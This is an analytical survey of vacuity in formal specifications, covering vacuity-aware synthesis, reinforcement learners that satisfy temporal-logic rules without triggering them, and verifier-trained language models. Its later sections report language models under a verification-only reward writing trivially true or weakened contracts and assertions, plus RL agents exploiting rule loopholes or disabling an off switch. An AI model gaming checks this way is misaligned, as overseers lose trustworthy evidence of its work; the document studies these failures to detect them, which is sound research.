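Bloem, Chockler and colleagues (2021), in *Vacuity in synthesis*, deal with the permanent grant by building the vacuity check into synthesis. The paper extends a 2017 conference version. Its starting point is the formula

A φ ∧ E ¬φ[ψ₁ ← ⊥] ∧ E ¬φ[ψ₂ ← ⊥] ∧ …,

where A means "on every execution", E means "on at least one execution", and ⊥ stands for the strictest replacement, true or false. The system must satisfy φ everywhere and must also have an interesting witness for each elementary part ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on. An engineer can't write this in LTL, which describes what all executions have in common and can't demand that a particular kind of execution exists.

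Some of the witnesses exist in every system. For example, if r is an input in G(r → F g), replacing g with false gives the witness formula F r, "a request occurs". Every system has an execution that satisfies this formula because the environment controls r. Replacing r with true instead gives FG ¬g, "grants eventually stop". A system that grants permanently has no such execution, so requiring this second witness excludes it.

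The running example in *Vacuity in synthesis* is an arbiter that must eventually answer every request from two clients and never grant both access at once. The smallest solution has two states and alternates between the two grants, ignoring requests. Kress-Gazit and Torfah discuss the same solution and suggest preventing it by hand, replacing each rule G(r → F g) with G(r ↔ F g). No arbiter can satisfy the new rule as printed, because if no request comes at the first step, the rule forbids grants forever, but a request at the second step requires one. Asking for witnesses avoids this kind of mistake because the engineer doesn't have to specify when grants are forbidden.

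The synthesis tool uses a solver to search for a system with a fixed number of states. To ensure that φ holds on every execution, the tool combines the unknown system with an automaton that recognises violations. An execution violates φ if it passes through certain marked states of the automaton infinitely often. The solver must number the combined states so that the numbers never fall along a transition and always rise when leaving a marked state. A loop through a marked state would make this impossible, so a valid numbering proves that no execution violates φ.

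For a witness, the solver must find one suitable execution. The tool now uses an automaton that recognises the witness formula, and the solver selects a path on which the numbers fall at every step until it reaches a marked state, after which the numbers may restart from any value. The numbers can't fall forever, so the path must keep returning to marked states. Bloem and colleagues show that adding these constraints doesn't change the problem's asymptotic complexity.

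Witnesses also help against defeated assumptions, but the engineer has to choose them carefully. In the specification that the never-granting arbiter satisfies, replacing the grant in the guarantee with false yields a witness condition that requires the system to have an execution on which both assumptions hold. This excludes the never-granting arbiter, which has no such execution. A single witness is not enough to exclude the selective arbiter, because that arbiter does have such an execution.

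Requiring a witness for an assumption can make the system worse. If the engineer replaces GF r in that specification with true, the witness is an execution on which the arbiter fails to answer a request at the next step. An arbiter that answers every request at the next step doesn't depend on the assumption, so it has no such execution and would have to delay or ignore a request to produce one.

### Ranking systems by their witnesses

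A system with one witness passes the test, even if that witness is the only execution on which it behaves sensibly. Bloem and colleagues therefore compare systems by how many witnesses they have. Let V(M, φ_ψ) be the set of input sequences for which the system M produces an interesting witness for the part ψ. A system M₂ is at least as interesting as M₁ if

V(M₁, φ_ψ) ⊆ V(M₂, φ_ψ) for every ψ,

and strictly more interesting if at least one of these sets is also larger. This is a partial order, so two systems may each have witnesses that the other lacks.

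The selective arbiter does badly in this comparison because it has witnesses for the grant in the guarantee only among input sequences that begin with a request. The arbiter that answers every request at the next step has a witness for every input sequence with infinitely many requests, the most any arbiter could have.

For G(r → F g), there is a best result. The witness formula is FG ¬g, and grants can stop for good only if requests do, so a system that stops granting for good whenever requests stop for good has every possible witness. The paper shows two such systems that differ when no request ever comes. One never grants, and the other grants once at the start. The order depends only on which input sequences lead to a witness, so the two are equivalent, and a system that makes a million unnecessary grants before it stops would rank just as high.

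Other specifications have several best systems that can't be compared. In one example from the paper, a request at the first step must lead to two grants, g₁ and g₂, at the second step, and at least one grant must come then even without a request. The rule requiring g₁ after a request needs a witness execution without g₁, and the rule requiring g₂ needs one without g₂. When there is no request, a system can give only g₂, which provides the first witness, or only g₁, which provides the second, but it can't do both. The formula that asks for a witness for every part therefore has no solution, even though the original specification is easy to satisfy.

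### A chain without a most interesting system

Some specifications have no most interesting system at all. The example in *Vacuity in synthesis* is

(G r) → (F g),

For the property "if the request stays on forever, a grant comes at some point", the only useful witness is an execution in which no grant ever comes.

The system has no information about whether the request will stay on, so it needs a rule for how long to wait before granting. Let Mₖ be a system that grants once the request has been on for the first k + 1 steps, and never grants if the request goes off before then.

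| How long the request stays on from the start | M₀ | M₁ | M₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | No grant | No grant | No grant |
| 1 step | Grant | No grant | No grant |
| 2 steps | Grant | Grant | No grant |
| 3 steps or more | Grant | Grant | Grant |
| Forever | Grant | Grant | Grant |

Every "No grant" is a witness. M₁ has all the witnesses of M₀ and one more kind, M₂ has more still, and the chain never ends. There is no best system outside the chain either. If the request stays on, the specification requires any correct system to grant eventually, say at step t. The system then also grants on every input sequence that matches this one up to step t, including those where the request goes off immediately afterwards. A system that waited longer would give no grant on some of those sequences, so it would be more interesting.

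Service gets worse as the chain gets longer. With k equal to a million, a client whose request stays on has to wait more than a million steps, yet the order ranks this system above M₀. Whether the longer wait is good depends on whether the engineer means G r as a trigger or as an assumption about the client, which the formula doesn't distinguish. If it is a trigger, the longer wait avoids unnecessary grants. If it is an assumption, the system withholds the guarantee whenever the assumption fails, which is what "Don't be Lazy" warns against.

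### The search in PARTY

The method is implemented in PARTY, an existing synthesis tool. Limiting the number of states leaves only finitely many systems to compare, so if any of them satisfies the specification, a most interesting one exists, though it may not be unique.

PARTY starts from a system that satisfies the specification and looks for a better one. It runs the current system and the unknown new one side by side on the same inputs. The new system must satisfy φ, produce a witness wherever the current one does, and produce at least one that the current one lacks. If the solver finds such a system, that system becomes the starting point for the next round. If it finds none, the user can stop or allow more states. Each round adds variables, and the running time can grow exponentially with their number, so the search may eventually become too slow. The user can also stop earlier, when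 the system seems to do what they intended.

Intentions are hard to measure, so Bloem and colleagues tested whether the method could make up for missing rules. They removed some rules from the complete specifications of three two-client arbiters and ran PARTY on the remaining rules.

| Arbiter | What the full specification requires | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Next" | A grant at the next step if and only if the client made a request | 3 |
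| "Full" | A grant for every request eventually, and no unnecessary grants | 4 |
| "Pnueli" | A grant after each request, which stays on as long as the request does | 1 |

In all three cases, the final system satisfied the full specification, including the rules PARTY wasn't given. It differed from the system synthesized from the full specification. The authors stress that success isn't guaranteed in general.

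The test also favoured the preference for more witnesses, because the rules missing from each arbiter were the ones that limit grants to clients who request them, and the witnesses reward this restraint. If the engineer had forgotten a different kind of rule, such as a deadline, the preference would probably not have restored it. The chain of systems that wait longer and longer suggests that it could even favour longer delays.

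As Bloem and colleagues expected, non-vacuous synthesis took longer on average than ordinary synthesis, but the extra time was moderate for a single round. They also ran both methods on 164 benchmark specifications with a 60-minute limit. Ordinary synthesis found a system for 85 of them, and non-vacuous synthesis ran out of time on 3 of those 85.

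## Do reinforcement learners choose vacuous solutions?

Reinforcement learners sometimes choose vacuous solutions. In one grid task, a learner could satisfy its specification by two equally rewarded routes, one of which never triggered the rule under study. When the reward depended only on satisfaction, 44 of 50 trained policies took that route. In each of several other tasks, either all the learners triggered the rule or none did, regardless of the type of reward.

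These results come from Bacchiani's *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, an audit of policies trained on temporal-logic specifications. A vacuous solution from a synthesis tool shows only that the specification allows vacuous solutions. The audit also examines whether the learner had an alternative in its environment and whether another reward would have led to a different solution.

### Two routes across the ice

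FrozenLake is a standard test problem in which an agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. In Bacchiani's version, moves have no random element, and one route to the goal crosses an optional square called act. An agent that steps on this square must later perform a reset. The specification is

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset),

or "reach the goal, never fall into a hole, and follow every act with a reset".

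The agent can cross act, reset, and then go to the goal, or it can take a route that misses act altogether. Both routes satisfy the specification and earn the same task reward. But an agent's success on the second route is no evidence of whether it would reset after crossing act, which matters if someone later blocks its usual route.

### A vacuity score for a policy

A model checker's vacuity check gives one answer for all executions of a system. A learned policy may trigger a rule on some executions and avoid it on others, so Bacchiani uses a probability instead. For a part ψ of the specification φ, the conditional vacuity of a policy π is

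V_ψ(π) = P(the execution satisfies φ[ψ ← ⊥], given that it satisfies φ),

where ⊥ is again the strictest replacement for ψ. For reset, the strictest replacement is false, which turns the last rule into G ¬act.

Suppose a policy that makes some random choices produces these five executions:

| Execution | Probability | Satisfies the specification? | Still satisfies it with reset replaced by false? |
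|---|---|---|---|
| start, goal | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| start, reset, goal | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| start, act, reset, goal | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| start, act, goal | 0.1 | No | Excluded |
| start, hole | 0.1 | No | Excluded |

The score is (0.4 + 0.1) / (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.625. The second execution counts as vacuous even though it contains a reset, because nothing required the reset.

Dividing by the number of successful executions keeps failures from lowering the score. If a policy fell into a hole 90% of the time and otherwise went straight to the goal, its score would be 1. Dividing by all executions would give 0.1, even though all its successes were vacuous.

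A high score can be the environment's fault. Bacchiani therefore also calculates an environmental floor, the lowest score that any sufficiently successful policy can have:

V_min(η) = the minimum of V_ψ(π) over all policies π that satisfy φ with probability at least η.

If the only safe way to the goal bypassed act, the floor would be 1, and no learner could score lower. If the floor is 0 and a policy scores 1, the learner chose the vacuous solution. In a small environment, Bacchiani can find the floor exactly by listing action sequences or solving a series of linear programs that narrow it down.

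The floor doesn't show whether triggering the rule would be sensible, since the only policy that does so might take a long detour. For this reason the audit also compares each policy with others that perform about as well:

excess(π) = V_ψ(π) − the average V_ψ of the other comparable policies.

Policies count as comparable if their satisfaction probabilities differ by no more than 0.02 and their task returns by no more than 5% of the possible range. A policy's excess is its score minus the mean score of the other comparable policies. If four comparable policies score 1, 1, 1 and 0, each of the first three has an excess of 1 − 2/3 = +0.33, and the last has 0 − 1 = −1. The excesses always add up to zero when all the policies belong to one comparison group, so they can show that one kind of training leads to more vacuity than another, but not how common vacuity is overall.

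### What the reward changed in FrozenLake

Bacchiani trained the agents with tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return for each action in each situation and updates the estimates after every step. A situation includes the part of the specification still to be fulfilled, so an agent on a given square can tell whether a reset is still required.

The experiment used three rewards, each in 50 runs with different random seeds. The first was the ordinary task reward, which ignores the specification. The second was sparse acceptance, a single reward at the end of an episode that satisfies the specification. The third added distance-based shaping, which rewards the agent during the episode for getting closer to satisfaction.

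| Reward | Mean excess vacuity of reset | 95% interval | Policies that never trigger the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse acceptance | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 | 44 of 50 (88%) |
| Task reward only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 | 28 of 49 (57%) |
| Distance-based shaping | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 (48%) |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. On a map with no randomness, a policy with fixed choices always follows the same route, so it scores either 0 or 1, and a positive excess means it scored 1. Bacchiani reports 44 positive values for sparse acceptance. Given that count, the published means fit only counts of 28 and 24 for the other two rewards, assuming all the policies belong to one comparison group. One task-only policy has no score because it never satisfied the specification.

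The floor for `reset` is 0, and a route that triggers the rule earns the same task reward, so the environment did not force these agents to avoid `act`. Still, 96 of the 149 policies avoided it.

The task-only row is the most useful for interpreting the others because those agents learned without the specification. Of these agents, 57% missed the act square, so some of the vacuity under sparse acceptance is to be expected from agents that simply head for the goal. Sparse acceptance raised the share to 88%, and the two intervals in the table don't overlap.

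The evidence that shaping reduces vacuity is weaker. The interval for shaping overlaps with the one for the task reward alone, and about half of the shaped policies still avoided the trigger. Bacchiani concludes that shaping tends to make the reset rule more relevant than in comparable policies. That is correct for a comparison group in which a third of the policies come from sparse acceptance, but it doesn't show that shaping makes an agent more likely to trigger the rule than training without a specification.

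Both routes are optimal under all three rewards, so the agents were breaking a tie. Sparse acceptance probably has its effect because of the order in which agents discover the two solutions. An agent that wanders onto act early in training earns nothing unless it also happens to reset before the end, while an agent that misses act only has to find the goal. Agents would then earn reward on the avoiding route first and take it more often. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

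Bacchiani repeated the FrozenLake runs with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, and with other learning rates and exploration schedules. Bacchiani also tested SARSA, a related algorithm that learns from the action the agent takes next instead of the one that currently looks best. According to Bacchiani, these checks make it hard to dismiss the result as an accident of one seed or reward scale.

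### Tasks in which the reward made no difference

The Taxi task has an agent pick up a passenger and drop them off within 22 steps. Bacchiani added a maintenance warning and the rule

G(maintenance_flag → F visit_R),

which requires a visit to the maintenance location R after a warning. With five seeds for each reward, every learned policy avoided the situation that sets off the warning, so the visit was vacuous in all 15.

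Bacchiani classifies this as "invariance", meaning that the rule plays the same role whatever the reward. The label requires either a floor showing that the environment fixes that role or uniform results across the learners. Uniform results alone do not show that the environment forces the agents to avoid the warning. The agents may all avoid it because a detour for maintenance has no benefit.

Two more cases came from OfficeWorld, in which a robot collects coffee and mail and takes them to an office. The specification allows either order of collection, so a robot that fetches the coffee first never uses the part about fetching the mail first. The part for each order was vacuous in roughly half the runs, and the intervals for all three rewards included zero. This vacuity is harmless, like that of an arbiter that never needs its wait signal, because the robot has to collect in some order and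 leaving the other unused doesn't indicate a missing ability.

The other OfficeWorld rule, G ¬decoration, forbids the robot to enter squares with decorations. Every learner took a route around them that adds no distance, so obeying the rule required no sacrifice. A substitution test wouldn't reveal this, because replacing "no decoration" with false produces a rule that no execution can satisfy. To learn whether the rule affects behaviour, an engineer would have to put a decoration on the shortest route.

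A water-tank controller gave the opposite result. The rules require it to stay in a new mode for a few steps after switching, and it can't satisfy them vacuously by never switching, because the water level forces it to switch. Controllers trained with either of the specification-based rewards satisfied the specification with probability close to 1, and the vacuity score for the switching rules was 0.

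### When a learner finds no satisfying policy

The score is undefined for a policy that never satisfies its specification. This happens in several of Bacchiani's tasks for at least one reward. The first two rows below are grid tasks from published work on shields, which are filters that block an agent's unsafe actions. The others come from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test problems from DeepMind.

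| Task | Main demand | Task reward only | Sparse acceptance | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield, 9×9 grid | Visit all the colours, avoid walls, and stay off a bomb after a streak of contacts | Succeeds in 0 of 28 runs | 0 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| Shield, 15×9 grid | Visit all the colours, avoid walls, and move away after coming near an enemy | Succeeds in 0 of 11 runs | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach the goal without punishable behaviour while the supervisor is away | Satisfied half the time in all 50 runs | Half the time in all 50 | Always, in all 50 |
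| Safe Interruptibility | Reach the goal without disabling the off switch | Never satisfied in 47 of 50 runs | Half the time in all 50 | Half the time in all 50 |
| Whisky-and-Gold | Reach the gold without drinking the whisky | Always satisfied in 27 of 50 runs | Always, in all 50 | Always, in all 50 |

In the shield grids, Bacchiani trained agents for up to a million episodes on the task reward and up to two million on sparse acceptance, and none succeeded. The shaped agents needed at most 3,000 episodes to succeed. This form of shaping has the same best policies as sparse acceptance, so the difference is only in how easily the agent finds them. These counts cover only success, so they don't show whether the shaped agents ever triggered the bomb rule.

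In Safe Interruptibility, the two specification-based rewards did as well as possible, because chance limits any policy to a satisfaction probability of 0.5. The task reward led most agents to press the button that disables interruption. The task and the specification conflict here, so comparing the vacuity of the resulting policies would be meaningless.

In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) address the common problem of sparse rewards by replacing true and false with degrees of satisfaction between 0 and 1. "Not" becomes 1 minus the value, "and" becomes the minimum, and "or" becomes the maximum. "Always" takes the minimum over all steps, and "eventually" takes the maximum over later steps. They find that the resulting rewards match or outperform true-or-false ones, depending on the environment.

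This method can favour a vacuous solution directly. For G(act → F reset), the value is the minimum, over all steps, of

max(1 − act, the highest value of reset from that step on).

The value stays at 1 if act stays at 0, but if act reaches 1, the value falls to 0 until the reset. Suppose a reward monitor gives a reward equal to the value of the execution so far at each of ten steps, and the reset comes three steps after act. An agent that never acts receives a total reward of 10, while one that acts and resets receives 7. Bacchiani's shaping doesn't have this effect on the total, because its intermediate rewards cancel.

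### Removing a rule and retraining

A researcher might test whether a rule influenced training by weakening it, training a new agent, and comparing that agent with the original. In FrozenLake, replacing `reset` with `true` makes the reset rule impossible to break, so the agent only has to reach the goal and avoid holes. If agents trained with and without the reset rule behave alike, the rule seems to have had no effect.

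Bacchiani's theorem shows why this conclusion doesn't follow. When the original specification implies the weakened one, a policy that is certain to satisfy the original is optimal for both. An agent that misses act and reaches the goal is optimal with or without the reset rule, and so is one that acts and then resets. Two training runs with different specifications can end at the same policy, or at different policies that would each be optimal under the other run's specification.

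The theorem covers sparse acceptance and Bacchiani's form of shaping. It doesn't apply where no policy can satisfy the original specification with certainty, as in Safe Interruptibility. Adding a penalty for each step could remove the tie.

Bacchiani warns that a difference between the two agents may reflect only which optimal policy each happened to reach. That is true for a single pair of runs but too strong for many seeds, because the main FrozenLake result is itself a consistent difference between equally good solutions. If 50 agents trained with a rule mostly avoided act and 50 trained without it mostly didn't, removing the rule would have changed what training produced. The comparison still wouldn't show that agents needed the rule to reach either solution.

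Many weakened specifications are unsuitable for such a test for simpler reasons. Some are always true or always false, and some are equivalent to the original in the environment being used. In others, weakening two different parts gives the same result, which Bacchiani calls a collision. In the FrozenLake rule, for example, replacing act with false has the same effect as replacing reset with true, since both make the rule impossible to break. Retraining on the result couldn't show which part had mattered.

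Bacchiani checked 173 published specifications for these problems. Of these, 149 came from *DeepLTL* (2024), in which Jackermeier and Abate train neural-network agents to follow new specifications without further training. The other 24 came from work on reward machines, which describe rewards as small automata. Of the 4,526 candidate parts in the specifications, collisions affected 3,482, and only 631 (14%) passed the formula screening. In the three DeepLTL files, no candidate passed every check. Bacchiani trained no agents on these specifications, so the figures concern how people write them.

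A control experiment avoided the theorem's conditions by using two objectives, neither of which implied the other. One required the agent to visit the act square, and the other forbade it. Both were fully achievable and had the same task return. Every agent learned its objective, over 50 seeds for each. Bacchiani used maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero for identical distributions, to compare the squares the two groups visited. Its squared value was 0.618, far above the 0.026 that differences between seeds would explain (p = 0.0005).

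The control shows that the measurement can detect an effect of training, but it is an easy test because the agents learned to do opposite things. It does not show whether the same method could detect a slight effect of one rule among several, which would be harder.

### One main case and no replication yet

The evidence that a reward for satisfaction alone favours vacuous solutions comes from one task. Bacchiani added the optional act square to FrozenLake, which made two equally good routes possible. The 88% figure therefore does not estimate how often reinforcement learners in general avoid triggers. The audit is a single-author preprint from September 2026, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by early October. Elsewhere it uses published maps, rewards and specifications, which reduces the risk that the author tuned the environments to produce the results.

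Related evidence comes from research on agents that must follow social or legal rules. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that formally comply with a rule while exploiting loopholes in it to reach their own goals. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reports an example from another taxi simulation. The taxi may speed only when it is late, and it counts as late when it has a passenger in the evening. With a passenger on board, it loses 1 point per step at normal speed and 0.5 when driving fast. In one version, it loses no points for time that passes before the passenger is on board. The trained taxi waited for the evening before driving fast.

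This agent ranked actions first by expected rule violations and then by reward. The strict priority didn't prevent the behaviour, because waiting for an exception breaks no rule.

A vacuity check wouldn't flag the taxi either. The rule can be written as G(speeding → late), and the taxi triggers it by speeding. Replacing "late" with false gives "never speed", which the taxi violates. Replacing "speeding" with true gives "always late", which is false earlier in the day. Both parts of the rule therefore affect whether it is satisfied, but the taxi still defeats its purpose. The taxi also earns a higher reward this way, whereas in FrozenLake the solutions were tied.

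Alcaraz's test of responsibility resembles the environmental floor but applies to single actions. An agent is responsible for suspending a rule if another available action would have made the suspension less likely. In one example, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule, so it waits for extra passengers and then speeds. The tram could have left on time, so it is responsible for the delay.

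The thesis applies these ideas to six small deterministic problems. The policy with the highest reward behaved as intended in only one of them, where an obstacle blocks the road and a car can reach its destination only by the pavement. In three others, it broke the rule outright. In the remaining two, it relied on an exception although it could have reached the goal while complying fully. In one of these, a car drove on the pavement instead of taking another road around an obstacle. In the other, the tram waited for extra passengers and then sped. Alcaraz built the six cases to illustrate different kinds of avoidance, so one in six isn't an estimate of how often such policies behave as intended either.

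### Deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of values with a neural network, which makes larger problems possible but rules out most of Bacchiani's exact calculations. The vacuity score would still be easy to estimate. A researcher could run the trained agent many times, keep the successful episodes, and check each one against the stricter formula. If none of 300 successful episodes triggered a rule, the researcher could be 95% confident that the agent triggers it in fewer than about 1% of its successes. The floor is much harder to estimate because it depends on policies that nobody has trained. Bacchiani suggests approximating it with sampling methods, which would turn exact classifications into statistical claims.

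Posada-Moreno, Langbort and Trimpe apply Rule Status Assessment to reinforcement learning. The method describes an agent's behaviour at each time step in terms of LTL rules, so it could probably show when a rule's trigger occurred and when it didn't.

Standard evaluations don't directly show whether a particular trigger occurred. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests five methods for training agents on LTL specifications in 19 variants of navigation and robot-arm environments. It records how often agents succeed, how often they break a safety rule and how many steps they take. For tasks without an end, it counts visits to accepting states, which mark progress towards satisfying the specification.

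Their specifications sometimes block the loophole in another way. An example for coloured zones is

GF blue ∧ G(blue → F green) ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta).

The condition GF blue makes the agent visit blue again and again, so it can't satisfy the specification by staying away. But this also makes the trigger in the second rule redundant. If every visit to blue leads to green and the visits never stop, the agent visits green infinitely often. Conversely, an agent that visits green infinitely often always satisfies "blue → F green". The specification is therefore equivalent to

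GF blue ∧ GF green ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta),

which Guo and colleagues use as a separate test of recurring visits. The results for the two versions are almost identical, as one would expect. The best method, GenZ-LTL, averaged 55.84 accepting visits on the first and 54.91 on the second, and DeepLTL averaged 43.87 and 44.64. The benchmark presents the first version as a test of responding to a trigger, but an agent can pass it by alternating between the two zones without any link between blue and green.

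One specification in *DeepLTL* for LetterWorld, a grid of lettered squares, has a trigger that the agent can avoid. If the agent lands on a, b, c or d, it must later visit e, f and g in that order. An agent that avoids those first four letters can satisfy the whole specification just by visiting h and then i. Since the method aims to satisfy specifications efficiently, a well-trained agent may well prefer this route, and the success rate would count it as a success like any other.

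## What happens when the trained model also writes the specification?

A language model that writes its own specification can always pass verification, because the formula G true ("true holds at every step") is satisfied by every system, working or broken. The parked car in the driving study had to meet fixed rules, and it failed three of them. A model that writes the rules can weaken them and leave the design unchanged, so it doesn't need to park the car or block a ready signal.

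The weakening can also be gradual. Most specifications are lists of clauses that a system must satisfy in full, so deleting a clause never turns a satisfied list into a violated one. Suppose a tool has a 90% chance of proving each clause a model writes, independently of the others. A list of five clauses then passes 59% of the time, compared with 90% for a single clause. A pass-or-fail reward therefore favours the shorter list, even though the longer one describes the system better. A reward for the number of proved clauses would favour longer lists, but a model could then score ten by writing "true" ten times.

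### Assertions that pass on any circuit

Hardware engineers often write temporal specifications as SystemVerilog assertions. The arbiter's rule, for example, becomes

```
assert property (@(posedge clk) (req && ready) |-> ##1 grant);
```

where `|->` separates the trigger from the consequence. The simplest useless assertion is `assert property (1'b1)`. The constant 1'b1 means "true", so this passes on any circuit. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-CodeV-SVA*, use it to explain why a successful proof isn't enough to accept an assertion as training data. They train models to translate English descriptions into assertions, and "true" is a wrong translation of nearly every description.

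A standard vacuity check would miss an assertion that consists only of the constant true. Replacing the constant with false makes the assertion fail on every circuit, so the check treats the constant as relevant. To catch such an assertion, a tool has to test whether it holds for every possible sequence of signals, not just those a particular circuit can produce.

Other useless assertions are harder for a reader to spot. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a signal called term should equal the negative of mux_out when ctrl_comp is on, and mux_out itself when ctrl_comp is off. A language model wrote

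```
ctrl_comp |-> (term == (~mux_out + 1)) and !ctrl_comp |-> (term == mux_out)
```

In SystemVerilog, `and` binds more tightly than `|->`, so the formal tool reads this as

```
ctrl_comp |-> (((term == (~mux_out + 1)) and !ctrl_comp) |-> (term == mux_out))
```

The inner rule applies only if ctrl_comp is both on and off at the same step, so the assertion can never fail. It passed both the formal tool and a language model's check of whether it matched its description. The substitution test would reveal the problem, because the assertion still passes when the last comparison is replaced with false. A cover property on ctrl_comp would miss it, since ctrl_comp does switch on.

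Wu and colleagues therefore use the proof only as a first filter. They had a language model write assertions for 324,000 properties of open-source circuits, and the formal tool JasperGold proved 159,000 of them. The language model then translated each proved assertion into English and back, and JasperGold checked whether the new assertion was equivalent to the original. An assertion with the precedence mistake fails this test, because the model adds the missing brackets when it works from the English. About 105,000 pairs passed. In a sample of 50 pairs, human experts found that this selection raised accuracy from 68% to 96%.

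To measure each filter's effect, they trained Qwen3-8B on the data left after each stage. The scores below are the share of first attempts that were logically equivalent to a reference assertion.

| Filters on the training data | Training pairs | Score on expert-written tests | Score on rule-generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 324,000 | 44.1% | 78.8% |
| Proof | 159,000 | 51.2% | 76.5% |
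| Proof and back-translation | 105,000 | 63.5% | 77.2% |

Back-translation helped more than the proof on the expert-written tests, and neither filter made much difference on the others. But back-translation checks only whether an assertion matches its description, not whether the assertion is strong. If the model described 1'b1 as "this is always true", it could translate that back into 1'b1, and the pair would pass the filter. A later stage drops pairs that a weaker model translates correctly five times out of five, which would probably remove this pair.

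These filters are a precaution for supervised training. Wu and colleagues did not reward any model for passing proofs, so their results don't show a model learning to exploit them.

### How strong are generated assertions?

Mali and Karfa's vacuity rates of 22% to 33% came from only two circuits. *HierSVA* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve recent language models on 342 modules from BaseJump STL, an open-source hardware library used in manufactured chips. The benchmark records vacuous passes separately from other passes. None of the six earlier benchmarks in the paper's comparison reports vacuity.

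About 67% of the models' outputs compiled. In the runs that Nie and colleagues could evaluate, the formal tool proved 82.1% of the assertions non-vacuously. The rest include failed proofs as well as vacuous passes, so the vacuity rate across all twelve models was at most 17.9%. This is lower than any of Mali and Karfa's figures, although the models and circuits differ. The benchmark counts a pass as vacuous only if the trigger can never occur, so an assertion such as 1'b1, which has no trigger, would count as non-vacuous.

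Non-vacuous assertions can also be weak. Nie and colleagues inserted faults into the circuits, and the assertions caught 70.2% of the faults they could reasonably have caught. Formal-core coverage, which estimates how much of the design the proofs depend on, was only 36.2%. It was 75.5% for modules at the bottom of the design hierarchy and 5.9% for those one level below the top.

A smaller test used 28 pairs of correct and buggy circuits. Nie and colleagues gave the models the buggy version with an English description of the correct behaviour, then ran the models' assertions on both versions. Across 211 usable combinations of model and module, the assertions flagged 87% of the buggy circuits. But 40% of all alarms came from correct circuits, so the assertions also failed on about 58% of them.

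In this test, the models wrote false assertions more often than they missed a bug. Training them on proof success would penalise false assertions, and the easiest way to avoid those is to claim less. A model could also copy the circuit's behaviour, including the bug, into the assertion, which Nie and colleagues call "Mirror-RTL". Such an assertion passes, and a vacuity check may not flag it.

Inserted faults give a better measure of strength, but some faults have no visible effect. Krishnamurthy and colleagues return undetected faults to the language model for another attempt, and they reached detection rates of 90% to 100% on six of seven designs. On a memory controller, the rate stayed at 36.8% after four rounds. Some of the faults changed internal timing but caused no failure within the steps the proof covered. A reward based on this rate would penalise the model for faults that no assertion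 could catch within those steps. Nie and colleagues reduce this problem by listing faults to exclude for each module, after a manual audit.

### Contracts instead of temporal rules

The evidence from training against a verifier comes from Dafny, a programming language with machine-checked contracts. In a contract, `requires` clauses give a method's preconditions and `ensures` clauses give its postconditions. These are not temporal-logic specifications, but they have the same conditional form as the request rule. For an input x and an output y, a contract allows the pair (x, y) if

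Pre(x) → Post(x, y).

No input satisfies the Dafny precondition `requires false`, so it works like a temporal-logic specification whose trigger never occurs. The postcondition `ensures true` accepts any output. Under either contract, Dafny verifies any method that requires no other proof.

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses sets to describe the problem. Let ⟦P⟧ be the input–output pairs that the program can produce and ⟦S⟧ the pairs that the contract allows. The contract is sound if ⟦P⟧ ⊆ ⟦S⟧ and complete if ⟦S⟧ ⊆ ⟦P⟧. Dafny checks only soundness, which becomes easier to satisfy as the contract allows more. A reward for verification alone therefore does not favor contracts that exclude wrong outputs.

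### Weak contracts under a verification reward

Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, observed this kind of exploitation during training. They trained open Qwen2.5 language models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to write the missing contracts for Dafny programs. The models first learned Dafny's syntax from 3,000 examples, then went through reinforcement learning on another 4,500. In one setting, the reward depended only on whether the completed program compiled and verified.

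With this reward, the models left out clauses that were hard to prove and added clauses that are always true. One contract for a game board guaranteed that "abc" equals "abc" and that 11 is greater than 10. Another made a claim about every element of a list and then added "or true", so no list could violate it.

Other contracts were weak but not trivial. One method searches an n × n grid for a princess, marked "p", and returns her position. The reference contract guarantees that the returned square contains "p". The model trained on verification alone wrote a contract that guarantees only that each coordinate lies between −1 and n − 1. This excludes some outputs, but a method that always returned the top-left corner would satisfy it on any non-empty grid. A vacuity check on the guarantee wouldn't flag it, because replacing any one of the bounds with false makes the guarantee impossible to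 satisfy.

Yan and colleagues then added a reward for logical strength, which they call the subset reward. It compares the model's contract with a reference contract, and Dafny has to prove two statements:

- Pre_ref → Pre_model: the model's contract accepts every input that the reference accepts.
- Pre_ref → (Post_model → Post_ref): on those inputs, the model's guarantee implies the reference's guarantee.

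The input check prevents the model from avoiding difficult cases with a stricter precondition, and the output check prevents it from guaranteeing less than the reference. Neither check shows that the program meets its specification. For example, the impossible guarantee `ensures false` would pass the output check, so the program must still pass verification.

The table gives results on 512 held-out programs. "Strong" means at least as strong as the reference contract.

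| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | Verification reward only | Strength reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.6% verified, 18.0% strong | 92.8% verified, 20.7% strong | 65.8% verified, 30.1% strong |
| 3 billion | 48.0% verified, 26.6% strong | 85.2% verified, 30.7% strong | 75.0% verified, 44.7% strong |
| 14 billion | 62.9% verified, 34.2% strong | 92.6% verified, 37.3% strong | 85.9% verified, 55.3% strong |

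With the verification reward alone, the largest model's verification rate rose by almost 30 percentage points, but its share of strong contracts rose by only 3. Most of the extra passes therefore came from contracts that were weaker than the reference or that Dafny could not show to be as strong. The smallest model's verification rate was even slightly higher than the largest model's, so by then the rate was a poor measure of how well a model could describe a program.

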